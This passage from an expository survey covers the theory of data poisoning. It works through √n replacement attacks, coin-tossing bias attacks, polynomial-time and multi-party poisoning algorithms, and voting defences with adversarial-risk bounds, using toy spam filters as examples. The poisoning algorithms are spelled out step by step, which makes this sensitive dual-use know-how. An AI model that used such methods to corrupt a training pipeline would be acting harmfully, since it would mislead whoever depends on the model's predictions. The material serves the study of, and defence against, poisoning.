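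Average error alone does not distinguish these two learners. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that the usual PAC learning proofs bound the error only by something like a power of 1/n. Under such a bound, the chance of error on an individual point can still be large enough for the attack to work.

The theorem also gives a condition that any robust learner must meet. Suppose that a deterministic learner is trained on 10,000 examples and that, for at least half of all clean training sets, no choice of 1,000 correctly labelled replacements makes it mislabel a given test point. The average distance to A must then be at least 941, because otherwise more than half of the training sets would be within 1,000 replacements of A. By the first step of the proof, the learner's chance of mislabelling that point after training on clean data is at most e^(−177), or less than 10⁻⁷⁶. Some deterministic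 learners satisfy conditions like this on most test points, and so keep a low error even when an attacker targets a particular point.

### When the guarantee fails

The bad event must be possible to begin with. If a learner ignores its data and blocks every message, no number of replacements will make it let one through.

The event's probability must also not be exponentially small. Suppose that the toy filter trains on 10,000 correctly labelled messages, and that 10 per cent of all mail is spam with 6 or 7 links. Legitimate messages have at most 5 links. If the training set includes even one spam message with 6 or 7 links, the filter's midpoint is at most 6, and it blocks a message with 8 links. To let that message through with correctly labelled data, an attacker has to remove all of the roughly 1,000 spam messages with 6 or 7 links. The probability that a clean training set contains no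 such messages is 0.9 to the power of 10,000, or about 10⁻⁴⁵⁸. For an event this rare, the formula gives 2,447 replacements, which is more than the attack takes.

If ε = e^(−cn) for some constant c, the first term of the budget is n√(c/2), which is a fixed share of the data and grows in proportion to n instead of √n. Mahloujifar and colleagues note that if ε shrinks more slowly than exponentially, the share of examples the attacker must replace still tends to zero as n grows.

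The third assumption is that the examples are independent. If a single coin toss decides all n examples, the training set is all zeros or all ones with equal probability. The event "most examples are ones" then has probability 1/2, but if the set is all zeros, the attacker must change more than half of it. Partial dependence also weakens the guarantee. If 10,000 examples come in 100 independent batches of 100, the proof works with batches in place of examples, and for ε = δ = 0.01 it gives a budget of 31 batches. These may contain 3,100 examples, ten times as many as when the examples are independent. The examples do not need to share one distribution, so the theorem still holds if they come from different sources.

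The same independence assumption limits a related result on evasion. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that if a test input consists of n independent parts, changing about √n of them is enough to get almost any input misclassified, provided the model already makes some errors. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues warn that such arguments leave open what happens when the parts are not independent. Neighbouring pixels in an image, for example, are not. The assumption is easier to accept for poisoning because most of learning theory already treats training examples as independent draws, although real collections often contain copies and groups of documents from the same source.

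To choose the nearest member of A, the attacker in the proof must also know the whole training set, the learner and the true rule. Mahloujifar and colleagues report that in earlier work, attackers who could tamper with about a fraction p of the examples, without knowing the later ones, raised the error by an amount of order p. With p = 0.03, that is a few percentage points, whereas the error here rises from 1 to 99 per cent.

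The proof shows that suitable replacements exist but not how to find them. There are more than 10⁵⁸⁰ ways to choose 304 positions out of 10,000, even before choosing what to put there. Trying random replacements has practically no chance of working in the attachment example, because swapping 232 random messages for fresh ones typically changes the number of attachments by about 11, and the attacker may need a change of 232. Defenders can't rely on the search being hard, though, because Etesami and colleagues later found a polynomial-time attack that needs a number of replacements of the same order.

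### Randomised learners

With a randomised learner, a training set is no longer either inside A or outside it. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle this by defining the event on the learner's output distribution. For each training set S, let p(S) be the probability, over the learner's private random bits, that the model lets a certain message through. The statement "p(S) is above 1/2" is either true or false for each S, so the theorem applies. If the statement is true for 1 per cent of clean training sets of size 10,000, then 304 replacements can make it true for 99 per cent.

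For some randomised learners, however, no harmful event of this kind has an appreciable probability. Compare two learners trained on 10,000 messages, 10 per cent of which are legitimate. One gives every future message the label of the first message in its training set, so it lets them all through with probability 0.1 over the draw of the data. An attacker can make this certain by replacing that one message. The other is the label-copying learner, which picks the message to copy at random. On clean data its chance of letting messages through is also about 0.1, but each replacement changes p(S) by at most 1/10,000. With 304 replacements the attacker can raise it only to about 0.13, and would need about 4,000 to raise it above 1/2.

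McDiarmid's inequality now helps the defender. If one replacement changes p(S) by at most 1/n, the inequality applied to n·p(S) shows that p(S) exceeds its average by λ or more with probability at most e^(−2λ²n). For the label-copying learner, p(S) must exceed its average by 0.4 to rise above 1/2, so with 10,000 examples the probability of this on clean data is at most e^(−3,200). An attacker can still use the theorem to amplify smaller deviations, such as p(S) rising from 0.100 to 0.107, but these do little harm.

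This protection depends on the random bits staying private. Once the attacker has seen them, the learner is deterministic, and the theorem applies whenever, with those bits fixed, the bad event has a large enough probability over the data.

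## How does replacing random draws bias the outcome?

Unless an outcome is already certain or impossible, an attacker who replaces some of the random draws behind it can push its probability in a chosen direction. How far depends at least as much on how freely the attacker can choose which draws to replace as on how many are replaced. Suppose an outcome has probability 1/2 and depends on 10,000 draws. If the attacker controls a random 1 per cent of the draws, the probability of some such outcomes rises by less than half a percentage point. If the attacker can pick 100 draws to replace while watching them come up, the probability of any such outcome can rise by at least 14 points.

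Cryptographers studied this question first, as a problem about coin tossing. In a coin-tossing protocol, n parties who do not trust one another each announce a random message, and a fixed rule turns the messages into one bit, which might decide whether they sign a contract. A dishonest party wants to bias the bit. Training a deterministic learner has the same form, where the training examples are the messages and the bit is 1 when the bad event happens.

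Most of the attacks below use the running value from the proof of McDiarmid's inequality to guide their choices. Here it is the probability that the bit will be 1, given the draws so far and assuming all later draws are clean. It starts at μ, the probability without an attack, and ends at 0 or 1.

Two rules show how much the attackers differ. The first is the majority vote among 101 fair bits. The second, the scam rule, is a filter trained on 10,000 messages that lets a certain scam through unless at least one of those messages is an example of it. If the scam makes up about 0.007 per cent of mail, half of all training sets contain no example, so the scam gets through with probability 1/2.

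### Redrawing values

The resampling adversary, which Iverson and colleagues rank as the weakest, picks k positions at random and replaces their values with fresh draws from the clean distribution. The altered data have the same distribution as the original data, so the probability of every outcome stays the same. Redrawing five random bits reverses about one majority vote in ten, but equally often in each direction. If the new values come from a different distribution, even one fixed in advance, they can bias the outcome. For example, setting five random bits to 1 raises the chance that the majority vote is 1 from 0.50 to just under 0.70.

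An attacker who can only choose whether to redraw a value can still bias the outcome. In a p-resetting attack, the attacker gets access to each draw independently with probability p. The attacker can then keep the value or replace it with a fresh random draw, which is final. Researchers studied this attack because Bitcoin blocks are an attractive source of public randomness, and a miner with a share p of the computing power can withhold a block it dislikes so that another takes its place.

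*Learning under p-Tampering Attacks* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2017) gives a p-resetting attack that works on any rule. Let g be the running probability before a draw, and g(v) the running probability if the value v stays. When the attacker has access, it does the following.

1. Work out g(v) for the value v that came up.
2. Discard v with probability (1 − g(v))/(1 + pg) and accept a fresh draw, whatever it is. Otherwise keep v.

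This is a form of rejection sampling, because the attacker is likelier to reject values that make the bad event less likely. To find the bias, note that g(v) averages g over clean draws, so the attacker discards a value with overall probability (1 − g)/(1 + pg). The attack therefore multiplies the probability of ending up with v by

1 + p · [(1 − g) − (1 − g(v))]/(1 + pg) = (1 + p·g(v))/(1 + pg).

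Over the whole sequence these factors multiply, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. For a training set that causes the bad event, the last running probability is 1, so what remains is (1 + p)/(1 + pμ). The probability of the bad event rises from μ to

μ(1 + p)/(1 + pμ).

With μ = 1/2 and p = 0.1, the expected outcome rises to 0.524. For small p, the gain is about p/4, three times the p/12 that earlier work on Bitcoin established for balanced rules.

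### Putting in any valid value

Under p-tampering, the attacker gets access to randomly selected draws and may replace each with any value that the clean distribution could have produced. In learning, this is Valiant's malicious noise with the added condition that every label is correct.

The attack of Mahloujifar and colleagues changes the p-resetting attack in one respect. After discarding a value, the attacker also examines the fresh draw and may discard that as well, and it continues until it accepts one. It rejects v with probability (1 − g(v))/(2 − p − (1 − p)g). The same cancellation shows that the probability of the bad event rises to

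μ/(1 − p + pμ).

With μ = 1/2 and p = 0.1, the probability of the bad event under p-tampering is 0.526, only slightly higher than under p-resetting. The gap widens as p grows. Near p = 1, p-tampering makes the bad event almost certain, while p-resetting raises its probability only to about 2/3.

These formulas give the minimum bias an attacker can achieve against any rule, and many rules are easier to bias. Against majority, a p-tampering attacker writes a 1 wherever it has access. With p = 0.1, it controls about ten bits and gets a 1 with probability 0.84. The scam rule is much closer to the minimum. An attacker with access to about 1,000 of the 10,000 positions can replace any scam message that lands in one of them, but nine out of ten land elsewhere, so the chance that no scam message remains is about 0.5^0.9, or 0.536.

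The same attack works for randomised learners and for losses that take any value between 0 and 1. Its gain is then pν/(1 − p + pμ), where μ is the average loss and ν is the variance, over clean training sets, of the loss averaged over the learner's random bits. For a deterministic learner and a yes-or-no event, ν is μ(1 − μ). For the label-copying learner trained on 10,000 messages, of which 10 per cent are legitimate, ν is only 0.000009, so the guaranteed gain is almost zero. The attacker can still raise the chance of letting mail through by 0.9p if it puts a legitimate message wherever it has access.

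Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that a realizable problem that is PAC learnable without an attack stays essentially PAC learnable under p-tampering for every constant p below 1. All labels are still correct, so the true rule fits the altered data, and a learner that returns a rule with no training errors must also fit the clean examples. This protection can fail if an attacker with the same budget can choose which examples to replace after seeing them. If the budget is 5 per cent and one kind of spam makes up 3 per cent of mail, the attacker can replace every example of that spam, so the learner never gets one labelled as spam.

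### Choosing which draws to replace

A k-replacing attacker sees each draw as it arrives and may replace up to k of them. Under p-tampering, where the attacker doesn't choose which draws it can change, seeing the value first makes no difference, because the attacker can generate its own draw and treat it as the original. When the attacker chooses which draws to replace, seeing each value first lets it avoid using replacements on values that already suit it.

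The advantage of seeing the bits first is easy to calculate for majority. With five replacements, an attacker who sees all 101 bits turns the first five 0s into 1s and wins if at least 46 bits came up 1, which has probability 0.84. An attacker who must commit to a position before its bit comes up forces five bits to be 1 and then needs 46 more from the other 96. The probability of this is lower, just under 0.70, because about half of the forced bits would have been 1 anyway. The table gives the best result for each type of attacker. For p-resetting and p-tampering, the column headings give the average number of positions the attacker can access.

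| Attacker | 5 positions | 10 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Redraws random positions | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Keeps or redraws where chance allows | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Sets any value where chance allows | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Picks positions before seeing the bits | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Picks positions after seeing the bits | 0.84 | 0.98 |

In a majority vote, an attacker who chooses in advance which bits to replace gains almost nothing over one who is given random positions, because all bits count equally. Seeing the bits before choosing helps about as much as doubling the number the attacker can replace.

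The difference is far greater for the scam rule. An attacker who sees each message needs one replacement for each scam message. Half of all training sets contain none and about 35 per cent contain exactly one, so a single replacement lets the scam through with probability 0.85, and two raise that to 0.97. An attacker who could alter 1,000 randomly chosen positions had a probability of 0.536.

By Harper's theorem, threshold rules such as majority are the hardest to bias when the draws are fair bits and the attacker sees all of them before replacing any. In *Polynomial-time targeted attacks on coin-tossing for any number of corruptions*, Etesami, Gao and colleagues prove the same for an online attacker, who decides on each bit without knowing the later ones. With majority on 101 bits, five replacements can raise the probability of a chosen outcome from 0.5 to about 0.84, so they can raise it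 at least that far with any other balanced rule on 101 bits.

Foresight may help an attacker against a particular rule, but it does not improve what the attacker can guarantee against all rules that start with the same probability as some threshold rule. For other starting probabilities, an online attacker may need one extra replacement to match the guarantee of an attacker with foresight.

### Attacks that run in polynomial time

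The proof that about √n replacements can spoil any deterministic learner shows only that suitable replacements exist. A useful attack must also find them in a reasonable time, and it must work on training examples, which are not fair bits. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, turned the proof into an algorithm by adapting a coin-tossing attack that Kalai, Komargodski and Raz had designed for single bits. The attacker sets a threshold λ of about 1/√n and handles the draws one at a time.

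1. If some valid value would raise the running probability by at least λ, put it in, whatever came up.
2. Otherwise, look at the draw. If it would lower the running probability by more than λ, replace it with a value that does not lower it.
3. Otherwise, leave the draw alone.

Each draw that the attacker leaves alone moves the running probability by at most λ, so most of these effects cancel, and their total is typically of order λ√n. If λ is small enough, they are therefore unlikely to lower the running probability to 0. Each replacement raises this probability by at least λ, and it cannot exceed 1, so the attacker needs only about 1/λ replacements, which is of order √n.

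To raise the probability of the bad event from μ to ρ, the attack makes at most

(2/μ) · √(n ln(2/(1 − ρ)))

replacements on average. For n = 10,000, μ = 1/2 and ρ = 0.99, this is about 921. For μ = 0.01 it is about 46,000, more than there are examples. When the running probability starts at 0.01 and λ is also 0.01, a single draw that the attacker leaves alone can take it to 0, after which the bad event is impossible. The attacker has to make λ much smaller to prevent this, and then it replaces too many draws.

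In 2019, Etesami and colleagues removed this limitation by measuring changes as ratios. Their attacker replaces the draw when some value would multiply the running probability by at least e^λ, or when the actual draw would multiply it by e^(−λ) or less. The running probability can therefore never fall to 0 in one step, however small it is. If the running probabilities are exact, this attack always ends in the bad event.

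The number of replacements follows from the logarithm of the running probability, which has to climb from ln ε to 0 if the event has probability ε on clean data. Each replacement contributes at least λ, and each draw left alone loses at most λ²/2 on average. If N is the average number of replacements, then

λN − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best choice of λ gives N ≤ √(2n ln(1/ε)). For n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 303 replacements, twice the 152 that are enough on average for an attacker who knows the whole training set in advance.

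A real attacker has to estimate the running probability by sampling, and estimating a ratio is hard when the probability is tiny. The polynomial-time version of the attack therefore stops if the running probability falls too low, which rarely happens. It works for any event whose probability on clean data is at least 1/poly(n), and the number of replacements is of the same order as in the existence proof.

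### Very few replacements

These analyses let the attacker make unlimited replacements and show that it rarely makes more than about √n. They give no useful bound for an attacker limited to ten. The 2021 paper by Etesami and colleagues gives a bound for such small numbers of replacements, using a simpler attack. For each draw, the attacker finds the valid value that would give the highest running probability. If the actual draw would leave the running probability more than λ below that maximum, the attacker substitutes the best value. The attacker stops after k replacements.

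The argument begins with k = 1. An attacker with an unlimited budget and λ = μ/√n would cause the bad event with probability at least 1 − e^(−2), or about 0.865. In each such success, either the event happened with no replacement, which has probability at most μ, or the attacker made at least one. So the chance that it finds an occasion to use a replacement is at least 0.865 − μ. The single replacement raises the running probability by at least μ/√n, which gives a bias of at least (0.865 − μ)μ/√n. Repeating this reasoning for each further replacement shows that k of them raise the probability of the bad event to at least

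μ + (1 − (1 − μ/√n)^k) · (1 − e^(−2) − μ).

For n = 10,000 and μ = 1/2, the bound is 0.502 with one replacement, 0.518 with ten and 0.644 with a hundred. Majority on a similar number of bits would reach about 0.51, 0.58 and 0.98, so the constants could be improved. The dependence on k/√n is already optimal when k is at most of order √n, because no attacker can move majority by more than order k/√n.

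### From coin tossing to online poisoning

To poison a learner, the attacker treats the training examples as the random draws and replaces them only with correctly labelled examples. It can aim for any bad event it chooses, such as an error on one test point. It can do this without knowing how the learner works internally, as long as it can run the learner, draw clean examples, label them correctly and check whether a trained model has the unwanted property. Unlike the attacker in the existence proof, it uses only the examples that have already arrived, so it can work while a system is still collecting data.

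The attack runs in polynomial time but can still require a lot of computation. To estimate one running probability, the attacker repeatedly completes the training set with fresh draws, trains a model and counts how often the bad event happens. By Hoeffding's inequality, an estimate within 0.01 of the truth with 99 per cent confidence takes about 26,500 training runs. For n = 10,000 and μ = 1/2, the threshold in the attack with few replacements is only 0.005. Estimates within 0.001 would take about 2.6 million runs each, and the attacker needs estimates for several candidate values at every one of the 10,000 steps. This is feasible for a toy filter but not for a large neural network. The theorems therefore rule out defences that rely on the attack being exponentially hard, but they do not describe an attack that anyone would carry out at scale.

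Etesami and colleagues prove that any simpler search that fixes in advance which altered training sets to try needs exponentially many of them. So does any search that tries only sets close to the original, even though the solution is itself close. The successful attacks avoid both obstacles by using completions that differ from the actual data in almost every later example.

The attacks also work when draws depend on one another, provided later draws respond to the replaced values. Suppose the first of 10,000 posts is equally likely to be positive or negative, and every later post copies it. An attacker who changes the first post before the others appear can change them all with that one replacement. If the others already exist, changing the first leaves them as they were. Which case applies to real data depends on whether people react to the planted examples before the learner's owner gathers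 the rest.

### Fixed coalitions and corrupted sources

Many attackers cannot change which parts of the training data they control as opportunities arise. For example, someone who runs three websites can alter only what those sites contribute to a training set. In coin tossing, this corresponds to a fixed, or static, coalition, a group of participants that the attacker chooses before the protocol starts.

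An attacker who must choose which parties to control in advance needs many more of them. Kahn, Kalai and Linial proved that when each of n parties sends a single bit, some coalition of order n/log n can largely control any rule whose outcome is not already close to certain. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,100 parties out of 10,000, compared with about 100 for an attacker who chooses as it goes. Some protocols in which parties send more than one message can withstand coalitions chosen in advance that contain a constant fraction of the parties.

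Smaller coalitions still have some effect. Ben-Or and Linial considered every coalition of k out of m parties and the highest probability of a 1 that each can reach. The geometric mean of these probabilities is at least

μ^(1 − k/m).

For ten parties out of 100 and μ = 1/2, the bound is 0.5^0.9, or about 0.536, so at least one coalition of ten can make the outcome at least that likely. The bound is exact for the scam rule. If 100 sources contribute 100 messages each, any ten of them can keep the scam out of their own messages, which raises the probability that no message contains it from 0.5 to 0.536.

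*Multi-party Poisoning through Generalized p-Tampering* (Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed, 2018) applies this idea to training data from m providers. The attacker corrupts k of them but may have only partial control over each, perhaps because wholesale changes would arouse suspicion. The distribution of a corrupted provider's data must stay within total variation distance p of its honest distribution. When p = 1, the attacker controls the corrupted providers completely, and when k = m, the model includes p-tampering.

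They prove that if the bad event has constant probability without an attack, some such attack raises that probability by an amount of order p·k/m. For example, suppose 100 clinics (m) supply records, and an attacker controls ten of them (k) and can alter a fifth (p) of what each of those ten sends. Then p·k/m is 0.02, and the general bound raises a probability of 0.5 to roughly 0.5025. As with p-tampering, an attacker can achieve at least this increase against any learner, and a particular learner may be much easier to mislead.

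The analysis of ordinary p-tampering attacks assumes that the attacker gains access to each example independently at random, so it does not cover an attacker who controls a clinic and has access to many of its records together. Mahloujifar and colleagues handle this case with repeated rejection sampling. When the attacker controls the next example, it fills in the rest of the training set at random and trains a model. If the bad event happens, it submits the next example from that completion. Otherwise, it tries again with a new one. The attacker never has to estimate the running probability of the bad event. When that probability is 1/2, the attack needs two training runs on average for each controlled example, which is far less computation than attacks that choose positions need.

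An attacker who can decide along the way which providers to corrupt can bias the outcome much more. The k-replacing theorem also applies when each provider's whole contribution is treated as a single draw, so that n counts providers instead of examples. An attacker who sees each contribution before replacing it can therefore raise an outcome's probability from 1/2 to at least 0.644 by corrupting 100 of 10,000 providers, however many records each one supplies.

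The remaining case is an attacker who chooses which providers to corrupt as the protocol runs, but must corrupt each one before seeing its contribution. Kalai, Komargodski and Raz proved that corrupting about √n parties this way is enough to nearly fix the output of any protocol in which each party speaks once. In 2020 Haitner and Karidi-Heller extended the bound to protocols with any number of turns. Etesami and colleagues note that this resolved a long-standing conjecture of Ben-Or and Linial.

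For messages longer than one bit, both results guarantee only that the attacker can force a 0 or that it can force a 1, not that it can choose which. Under the scam rule, a committing attacker that wants the filter to block the scam needs to corrupt only one position and put a scam message there. If it wants the scam to get through, it has to guess where the scam messages will arrive, and corrupting 100 of the 10,000 positions raises its chance of success only from 0.500 to 0.503.

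## When is a deterministic learner safe from an attacker with a chosen target?

A deterministic learner can be safe on most test points if some rule in its class fits the clean data perfectly and the attacker alters only a small share of the training set. If the labels are noisy, every deterministic learner has some data on which an attacker who alters little more than √n of the n training examples can raise its error to about twice the lowest error of any rule in the class.

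### Adversarial risk

The √n theorem concerns one bad event at a time. Adversarial risk measures the share of test points that an attacker could make the learner get wrong. It is the chance that some alteration within the attacker's budget makes the learner err on a random test point.

Hanneke and colleagues show that adversarial risk is at least the larger of the learner's error on clean data and its instability, and at most their sum. Instability is the probability that some permitted alteration changes the learner's prediction, whether or not the original prediction was right.

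For a simple class of rules, the risk can be calculated directly. Suppose a filter like the toy one reads a finely graded spam score instead of counting links, and picks the cutoff with the fewest mistakes on 10,000 training messages. To get a spam message through, the attacker must make some cutoff above that message produce no more training mistakes than the true one. If 150 training messages have scores between the true cutoff and the target, the higher cutoff starts with 150 mistakes and the true one with none. Relabelling one of those messages narrows the gap by two, so about 75 alterations are enough. With a budget of 100 alterations, the attacker can reach only targets with at most about 200 training messages between them and the true cutoff. Such targets make up about 2 per cent of mail on each side of the true cutoff, so the adversarial risk is about 4 per cent.

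### When the altered share shrinks to zero

Classes other than cutoffs are also safe if the attacker's share of the data shrinks as the training set grows. Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) proved in *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning* that any class that is PAC learnable without an attack stays learnable against a chosen-target attack whose budget k grows more slowly than the training set size n. In the realizable case, the adversarial risk still tends to zero.

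The learner splits the n training examples into √(kn) blocks of √(n/k) examples, trains a separate model on each block and lets the models vote. Each altered example can spoil only the block it is in, so an attacker who alters k examples spoils at most a share √(k/n) of the votes. As n grows relative to k, the blocks get larger, which makes each model more accurate, and the share of spoiled votes falls.

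This learner still succeeds in the long run when the attacker can alter √n of the n training examples, the number that spoils any deterministic learner in the earlier theorem. With 10,000 examples and 100 alterations, it trains 1,000 models on ten examples each, and the attacker can spoil 10 per cent of them. With 100 million examples and 10,000 alterations, it trains a million models on 100 examples each, and the attacker can spoil 1 per cent.

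If the attacker can also reorder the data, consecutive blocks are no longer safe, because moving one example from the end to the front shifts every block. For this case, Gao and colleagues assign each example to a block by a random hash of its content, which the attacker may know. They number identical copies before hashing so that the copies do not all land in the same block.

### When the altered share stays constant

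When an attacker can alter a constant share of the training examples, being accurate makes a learner vulnerable for some classes of rules. Gao and colleagues show this for halfspaces, which classify points by which side of a plane they fall on. Here, the plane must pass through the origin. In their example, half of the data lie on a horizontal circle above the origin and have positive labels, and the other half lie on a matching circle below it and have negative labels. The horizontal plane through the origin separates the two halves perfectly.

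To get a target on the upper circle mislabeled, the attacker flips the labels on a short arc around it and on the arc of the lower circle directly opposite, through the origin. Each circle's distance above or below the origin equals its radius, so a plane tilted by just over 45 degrees cuts off exactly these two arcs and fits the altered data perfectly. The altered training set is identical to an honest one whose true rule is the tilted plane, so a learner that can learn any halfspace accurately will return a rule very close to that plane and mislabel the target.

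With a budget of 1 per cent, each arc can hold about a third of a per cent of the data. The same attack works at every point of both circles, so adversarial risk is close to 1 once a learner has enough data to bring its clean error well below the share of data on the arcs. Picking the rule with the fewest training mistakes kept the cutoff filter fairly safe, but it fails almost everywhere on the circles.

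In experiments on real data, Gao and colleagues also found that more accurate methods, such as convolutional networks, could be more vulnerable to chosen-target attacks. Dropout and L2 regularisation, two common ways to keep a network from fitting its data too closely, did not help. The halfspace theorem does not cover such networks. Gao and colleagues suggest that models which memorise their data are easier to mislead on one input, but this explanation is a conjecture.

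### The best error when some rule fits the data

A learner can avoid the attack on the circles by deliberately being less precise. Hanneke and colleagues proved that, in the realizable case, a deterministic learner can achieve the lowest possible adversarial risk, which is of order dη, where d is the VC dimension and η is the share of training examples the attacker controls.

The learner again trains models on separate blocks and takes a vote, but it sets the block size using η alone. Suppose d = 3 and the attacker may alter 100 of 100,000 examples, so η = 0.001.

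1. Split the data into 7ηn blocks, which is 700 blocks of about 143 examples.
2. Train a model on each block with the one-inclusion graph algorithm of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth. On m clean examples, its expected error is at most d/(m + 1), which is about 2.1 per cent here.
3. Give each test point the label that most of the 700 models choose.

The attacker can spoil at most 100 models, one in seven. If fewer than a sixth of the clean models were wrong about a test point, then at most 216 are wrong after the attack, short of the 350 needed to change the result. On average, 2.1 per cent of the clean models are wrong. Markov's inequality says that the probability of a non-negative quantity reaching a given threshold is at most its average divided by that threshold. The share of wrong models therefore reaches a sixth on at most 6 × 2.1 = 12.6 per cent of draws, so the adversarial risk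 is at most 12.6 per cent, or 42ηd in general.

The planes in the two-circles example also have d = 3, so the same guarantee applies. With η = 0.001, a learner that fits the data as closely as possible is wrong at nearly every target, while the vote is wrong at 12.6 per cent of them at most.

More data does not improve this guarantee if η stays the same. With 10 million examples and 10,000 alterations, there would be 70,000 models, each still trained on about 143 examples. Larger blocks would make each model more accurate, but there would be fewer models. If the 100,000 examples were split into blocks of 1,430, there would be only 70 models, and 100 alterations could spoil them all.

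### Why the error must grow with the VC dimension

The matching lower bound relies on rare kinds of input. Suppose mail consists of one common kind of message and ten rare kinds, with each rare kind making up 0.5 per cent of the mail. Every kind is either all spam or all legitimate, and the class contains every possible combination of these labels, so d = 11. A training set of 10,000 messages has about 50 of each rare kind, and the attacker can alter 100 messages.

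If the test message is of a rare kind, the attacker can relabel every training message of that kind, and messages of other kinds carry no information about the test message's true label. A learner that follows the labels is wrong once the attacker reverses them, while one that ignores them gives a fixed answer, which is wrong for half of the possible true rules. Averaged over those rules, any deterministic learner errs on at least half of rare messages, or 2.5 per cent of all mail.

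An attacker with no chosen target could relabel only two of the ten kinds at once, or 1 per cent of mail. An attacker who knows the test message can use the whole budget on its kind, so all ten are vulnerable. This difference accounts for the factor d. Gao and colleagues note that a learner can keep its error to order η when the attacker has no chosen target.

Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for every class except the most trivial, some realizable distribution forces an adversarial risk of at least ηd/32 or 1/100, whichever is smaller. The bound also holds for randomised learners, even if their random bits are private. The upper bound, 42ηd, is much larger, but they did not try to find the best constants. For the cutoff filter, with d = 1 and η = 0.01, the lower bound is 0.03 per cent and the upper bound is 42 per cent, compared with the 4 per cent calculated above.

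### How this fits with the √n attack

The attack in the √n theorem raises the probability of an error that already happens on some clean training sets. Hanneke and colleagues point out that results of this kind do not establish what fraction of test points is vulnerable. For the voting learner, that fraction can be small.

If the vote of the 700 models fails on a test point for one clean training set in a hundred, each model must be wrong on that point about 46 per cent of the time, because the models are trained on separate data and their errors on the point are independent. An attacker then needs only about 60 replacements to raise the chance of failure to 99 per cent, fewer than the general theorem allows. But the models are wrong on only 2.1 per cent of test points on average, so at most 4.6 per cent of test points can be this difficult.

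At a point where each model is wrong 10 per cent of the time, about 70 of the 700 models err on a typical training set. The attacker needs about 280 more to err but can change only 100. On clean data, the vote is wrong at that point with probability at most e^(−224), by Hoeffding's inequality. For an event this rare, the √n theorem gives a budget of about 3,800 replacements, so it does not contradict the guarantee.

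### The coin problem

Voting cannot give the same protection when the labels are noisy. Hanneke and colleagues show this with a problem that has only one input. The class contains two rules, "always heads" and "always tails". The training set is n tosses of a coin that comes up heads with unknown probability p, and the learner must predict one more toss. The attacker sees all the tosses, including the one to be predicted, and may alter a share η of the training tosses. Anyone who knew p would always predict the more likely side, so OPT is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

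Suppose the coin is fair, the learner sees 10,000 tosses and predicts whichever side came up more often, and the attacker may alter 100 of them. On clean data the learner errs half the time, as any predictor would. The number of heads has a standard deviation of 50, so in about 95 per cent of samples it is within 100 of 5,000, and the attacker can make the majority wrong. In half of the remaining samples, the majority is already wrong. The error therefore rises from 0.50 to about 0.98.

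The attack depends on the coin being nearly fair. The table gives the same learner's error for other coins, still with 100 alterations.

| Probability of heads | Error on clean data | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Changing the threshold at which the learner switches its prediction does not remove the weakness. A learner that predicts heads only when at least 60 per cent of the tosses are heads is safe with a fair coin. But if the coin comes up heads 60 per cent of the time, the share of heads is likely to be close to the threshold, and the attacker can again raise the learner's error to about 0.98. This is worse than before because OPT is now only 0.40.

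### Every deterministic learner has a hard coin

The proof shows that no other deterministic rule avoids this problem. Let α(p) be the probability that the learner predicts heads after n clean tosses of a coin with heads probability p.

If p = 0, every toss is tails. A learner that predicts heads from such a sample is always wrong although OPT is 0, so one can assume α(0) = 0. Likewise, α(1) = 1.

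The learner is deterministic, so it predicts heads on a fixed set of samples. A sample with h heads has probability p^h (1 − p)^(n − h), and α(p) is the sum of these terms over that set, so it is a polynomial in p and therefore continuous. Since α goes from 0 to 1, some coin with heads probability q has α(q) = 1/2.

With the coin q, half of all samples lead to each prediction. By concentration of measure, an attacker can therefore turn almost every sample into one that leads to the wrong prediction by altering a few multiples of √n tosses. Hanneke and colleagues use Talagrand's inequality to show that √(n ln(2n)) alterations succeed with probability at least 1 − 1/n. For n = 10,000 that is 315 tosses, and 211 are enough for an error of 99 per cent. OPT is never more than 1/2 in this problem, so the error is at least about 2·OPT.

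An attacker with a larger budget can widen the gap by starting from a coin that is easier to predict. Suppose q = 1/2 and n is a million. The attacker picks a coin with p = 0.45, so OPT is 0.45, and turns each tail in the sample into a head with probability 1/11. The altered sample has the same distribution as one from a fair coin. This step takes about 50,000 alterations, and the chance that it takes over about 2,600 more is at most one in a million. About 3,800 further alterations then force the wrong prediction. In total, the attacker alters 5.6 per cent of the tosses and raises the error almost to 1, which is 2·OPT + 0.1. The basic attack needs on the order of √n alterations, up to a logarithmic factor. In general, if the attacker alters a further share η′ of the tosses, for η′ up to 1/2, the error is at least 2·OPT + 2η′, minus a term of order 1/n.

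The theorem applies to any class with at least two rules, because two different rules disagree on some input, and every data point can be that input. In *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025) describe the theorem as ruling out deterministic agnostic learning against a chosen-target attack, and they prove that randomised learners avoid this limitation.

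### What noisy labels cost in a larger problem

The hard coins above are nearly fair or otherwise difficult to predict, but the result is also relevant when OPT is small, because a small share of noisy inputs is enough for an attacker to exploit. Suppose that 10 per cent of mail consists of newsletters that readers mark as spam half the time, and that a filter classifies everything else perfectly. OPT is then 0.05. Suppose also that the filter learns from 10,000 messages and gives newsletters the label that most readers chose. About 1,000 of the messages will be newsletters, so 100 alterations are almost always enough to reverse the majority. An attacker who knows how the recipient would label a newsletter can therefore make the filter give it the opposite label, which doubles the overall error to 0.10.

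The attacker gains most on borderline cases. For a bank, these would be applicants whose records suggest they are about as likely to repay as to default. A learner makes many mistakes on such cases anyway, but an attack lets an outsider choose what it predicts for them.

Hanneke and colleagues show that the voting learner, with a different algorithm for training its models, has an adversarial risk of at most C·OPT + O(dη), where C is a constant that does not depend on the class or the data. Treating every naturally noisy label as one more alteration would give a weaker bound, with OPT also multiplied by d. In their proof C is at least 6, so the bound guarantees nothing once OPT exceeds about 17 per cent. The lower bound implies that no deterministic learner can reduce C below 2, and they leave open the smallest value that can be achieved.

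### Learners that must stay within their class

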